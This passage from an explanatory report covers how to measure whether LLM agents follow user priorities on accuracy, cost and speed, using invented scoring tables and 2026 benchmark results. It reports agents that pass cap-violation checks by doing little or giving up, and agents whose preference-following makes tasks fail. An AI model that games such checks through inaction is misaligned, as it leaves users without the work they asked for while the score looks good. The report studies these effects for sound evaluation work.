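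To calculate regret, an evaluator needs results for the options the agent didn't choose, which usually means running them too. Regret also doesn't distinguish an agent that ignores the user's weights from one that applies them perfectly but overestimates its own memory. Measures based on rank avoid putting a dollar value on the loss but reveal less. *COMPASS* reports how often an agent's choice is among the top 5% of the available options, which doesn't show whether the other choices were slightly or much worse.

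For caps, the simplest measure is the share of runs that break one:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{runs with } c > K \text{ or } t > T}{\text{all runs}}$$

The violation rate counts a one-cent overrun the same as a $50 one, so the evaluator should also report the size of the overruns. An agent can also get a perfect violation rate by giving up immediately. Something similar may have happened in CRM-Agent-Bench, where Nemotron Super 3 120B passed the checks for prohibited actions and changes on 95.2% of the relevant tasks, the best result of any model, but ranked only 14th in overall success. It also made the fewest tool calls, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule. The share of tasks that an agent completes within the cap is therefore more useful than the violation rate alone.

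Showing that a violation rate is low also takes many runs. An agent that never breaks the cap in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate of about 3%. Staying within a cap is a different skill from predicting what a task will cost, which Lin and colleagues score with their ranges.

### Scoring every run under every priority

None of these measures tests adherence if the agent receives only one instruction. CRM-Agent-Bench, for example, compares models under one fixed protocol. Gemini 3.8 Flash may be cheap because of its price or because it used the fewest tokens, but neither explanation shows whether it would do more work for a user who asked for extra care. Claude Opus 5 might have cost much less if a user had asked it to save money.

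A test of adherence has to change the priority and keep everything else the same:

1. Write several priorities, each as an instruction for the agent and a matching $V$ and $w$ for the evaluator.
2. Run the same tasks under every instruction, several times each and in random order. Include some runs with no stated priority.
3. Record the accuracy, time and cost of every run.
4. Score every run under every priority, including the priorities that the agent didn't receive.

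The average score is

$$S_{ij} = V_j\,p_i - c_i - w_j\,t_i$$

where $i$ is the instruction the agent received and $j$ is the priority used for scoring. If the agent follows instructions, the runs told to favor priority $j$ should score best under priority $j$.

The figures in the next table are invented. The careful user values a right answer at $20 and each second saved at $0.002. The thrifty user values a right answer at $1 and doesn't mind waiting. The hurried user also values a right answer at $1, but values each second saved at $0.01.

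| Agent and instruction | Right | Seconds | Dollars | Careful score | Thrifty score | Hurried score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, told to be careful | 94% | 200 | 0.50 | **17.90** | 0.44 | −1.56 |
| Agent 1, told to be thrifty | 84% | 40 | 0.04 | 16.68 | **0.80** | 0.40 |
| Agent 1, told to hurry | 74% | 8 | 0.03 | 14.75 | 0.71 | **0.63** |
| Agent 2, told to be careful | 80% | 15 | 0.02 | 15.95 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
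| Agent 2, told to be thrifty | 81% | 15 | 0.02 | **16.15** | **0.79** | **0.64** |
| Agent 2, told to hurry | 80% | 15 | 0.02 | 15.95 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Bold marks each agent's best score in a column. Scores are comparable only within a column, because a higher $V$ raises every score. Agent 1 passes because its best score in each column comes from the matching instruction. Agent 2 behaves almost the same way under every instruction, and its thrifty runs score best in every column only because they happened to get one more answer in a hundred right.

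Agent 2 spends less than Agent 1 under every instruction, and for the thrifty user it comes within two cents of the best of the four options. For the careful user, however, its runs are worth $1.97 less than the stronger model's would have been. An evaluator who tested only thrift would miss this and conclude that Agent 2 follows the user's priority.

The test checks both the direction and the size of the agent's response. For any two instructions, adding the two margins gives

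$$(S_{11} - S_{21}) + (S_{22} - S_{12}) = (V_1 - V_2)(p_1 - p_2) - (w_1 - w_2)(t_1 - t_2)$$

The dollar costs cancel in the sum, so if only $V$ differs between the priorities, the sum is positive whenever the agent is more accurate for the user who cares more about accuracy. The sum therefore checks only whether the agent adjusts in the right direction, while the individual margins also check the size of the adjustment. For example, an agent that spends an extra $5 to gain one percentage point of accuracy has moved in the right direction, but it fails the careful column because the gain is worth only 20 cents to the careful user.

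If the instruction is in words, the evaluator's $V$ is only one interpretation of it, so the result should hold for a range of values. Agent 1's careful runs stay ahead in the careful column for any $V$ above $7.80. An agent that always answers from memory would pass the consistency tests described earlier, but it fails this test because its results don't change with the instruction. The evaluator also compares each agent with itself, so general ability matters less here than in ToolOrchestra's preference score, which an agent can raise by solving more tasks.

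A poor result doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the priority or failed to act on it. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately on 480 web tasks where agents had to infer a preference, such as cycling instead of driving, from a user's past browsing. GPT-5 mini's behavior matched the preference in 29.8% of tasks, but it completed only 11.7%. When given the preference directly, it completed 62.9%. An evaluator should therefore publish the accuracy, time and cost for each instruction along with the scores.

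### What distorts the measurements

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, reports that such comparisons normally hold the tasks, model versions, tool permissions, run limits and prices fixed. Even then, several things can make an agent seem to follow the stated trade-off more or less closely than it does.

Caching can distort cost comparisons because providers charge less for input they have recently processed. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, or 50 cents if they come from the cache. If the careful runs come first and the thrifty runs reuse 100,000 tokens of the same text, the price of that text falls from 50 cents to five without any change in the agent's behavior. CRM-Agent-Bench and EEGAgentBench avoid this by charging the full rate for all input, but then an agent gets no credit for arranging its work to reuse cached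 text. It is better to report both the cost at list price and the actual bill, as *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) does for Claude Sonnet 5.

CRM-Agent-Bench uses Gemini 3.8 Flash's introductory price, which runs until the end of 2026. If that price doubled, Gemini would still be more accurate and cheaper than Opus, but each extra success over Luna would cost about $1.72 instead of $0.71. An evaluator who stores token counts can recalculate costs when prices change.

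Heavy server load slows an agent down, so if all the runs that ask for speed take place on a busy afternoon, the agent will seem to ignore the request. Alternating the instructions from one run to the next spreads the busy periods across all the instructions.

In CRM-Agent-Bench, GPT-5 mini simulates the user, and the reported cost and delay cover only the tested agent. A real person might take minutes to answer a question, so an agent that asks many questions looks faster in the benchmark than it would be with real users.

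**Model judges.** GPT-5 mini also grades the replies in CRM-Agent-Bench, but code checks the actions and records. Banerjee and colleagues examined four systems closely and found that grading only the replies would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. A judge may also favor its own answers. In Zellinger and Thomson's study, Llama 3.1 405B graded all the answers and was also the first model in one of the cascades. That cascade beat the strongest model used alone at error prices up to $10,000, while the other cascades generally lost their advantage at error prices above ten cents. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to Llama's ability to detect its own errors, but acknowledge that using it as the judge may have made that ability look greater than it is. They expect the effect to be small because the judge was given the correct answers. In a test of adherence, the judge of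 accuracy also shouldn't be given the stated priority, or it may score an agent higher for sounding careful.

**Results from too few runs can mislead.** Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 tasks in each of the second and third runs of CRM-Agent-Bench, but the outcome changed on 30 individual tasks. GPT-5.5 moved from joint fifth place to joint second. In the invented table, Agent 1's lead in the careful column reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 runs per instruction, even if time and cost don't vary. Those runs should cover many different tasks, since repeating 20 tasks ten times would mostly show how the agent handles those 20. Testing three instructions three times each on all of CRM-Agent-Bench would cost about $145 for Gemini and $1,719 for Opus at the first run's rates.

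### When following a preference more closely is worse

An agent can cut spending too far when asked to be thrifty. Suppose Agent 1 responded to the thrifty instruction by answering from memory, which costs one cent and has a 70% chance of being right. It would do better than before on a measure based only on spending. But its thrifty score would fall from 0.80 to 0.69, because the lost accuracy is worth more to the user than the money saved.

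A complete set of weights prevents this, as long as the weights reflect what the user wants. The danger comes from incomplete preferences such as "keep it cheap", which don't specify when to stop saving or which tasks they apply to. Some 2026 benchmarks test whether a model declines to apply a stored preference, filling the gap that Ding and colleagues pointed out. *Beyond Preference Following* (Ji, Sun and Lu, 2026) describes two of them, RPEval and BenchPreS, which test a model's decision to use or ignore what it remembers about a user. The paper also introduces PCA-Bench, which measures how much damage following a preference does.

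PCA-Bench pairs each of its 64 rewriting tasks with four preferences: one that is compatible with the request, one that competes with a goal of the task, one that contradicts an explicit requirement and one that is irrelevant. For example, a request for a notice about a room change might suggest opening with the new room and time, while the user's profile says to explain the reason first. One judge grades the result without seeing the preference, and whether the text follows the preference is judged separately.

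Ranking models only by how often they follow preferences can put the one that loses the most quality first. When preferences competed with the task's goals, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed them in 84.9% of cases, the highest rate of the three models tested. It also had the highest rate of meeting all requirements while following the preference. But in cases where all three models did both, its quality fell the most compared with its own answers without a profile, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell by 0.28 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by 0.29.

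Ji and colleagues also count "harmful overrides", in which a response follows the conflicting preference and fails the task. DeepSeek had 19 in 192 responses, Gemini two and GPT-5.6 Luna none. In each case, the same model had passed the task without a profile. This suggests that the preference caused the failure, but a model can also fail on a second attempt for other reasons. The test used only 64 tasks, and another language model graded the responses.

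PCA-Bench covers preferences about writing, such as tone and length. The closest measurement for thrift and impatience is the count of worsened tool settings in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, which covers only preferences irrelevant to the task. An evaluator could extend PCA-Bench's design to spending by giving an agent one research task and varying the request for thrift. In the version where the preference conflicts with the task, the task would require two independent sources and the user's profile would say to avoid paid searches. If the second source is available only through a paid search, an agent that skips the search has followed the preference but failed the task, and the score should count that as a failure.
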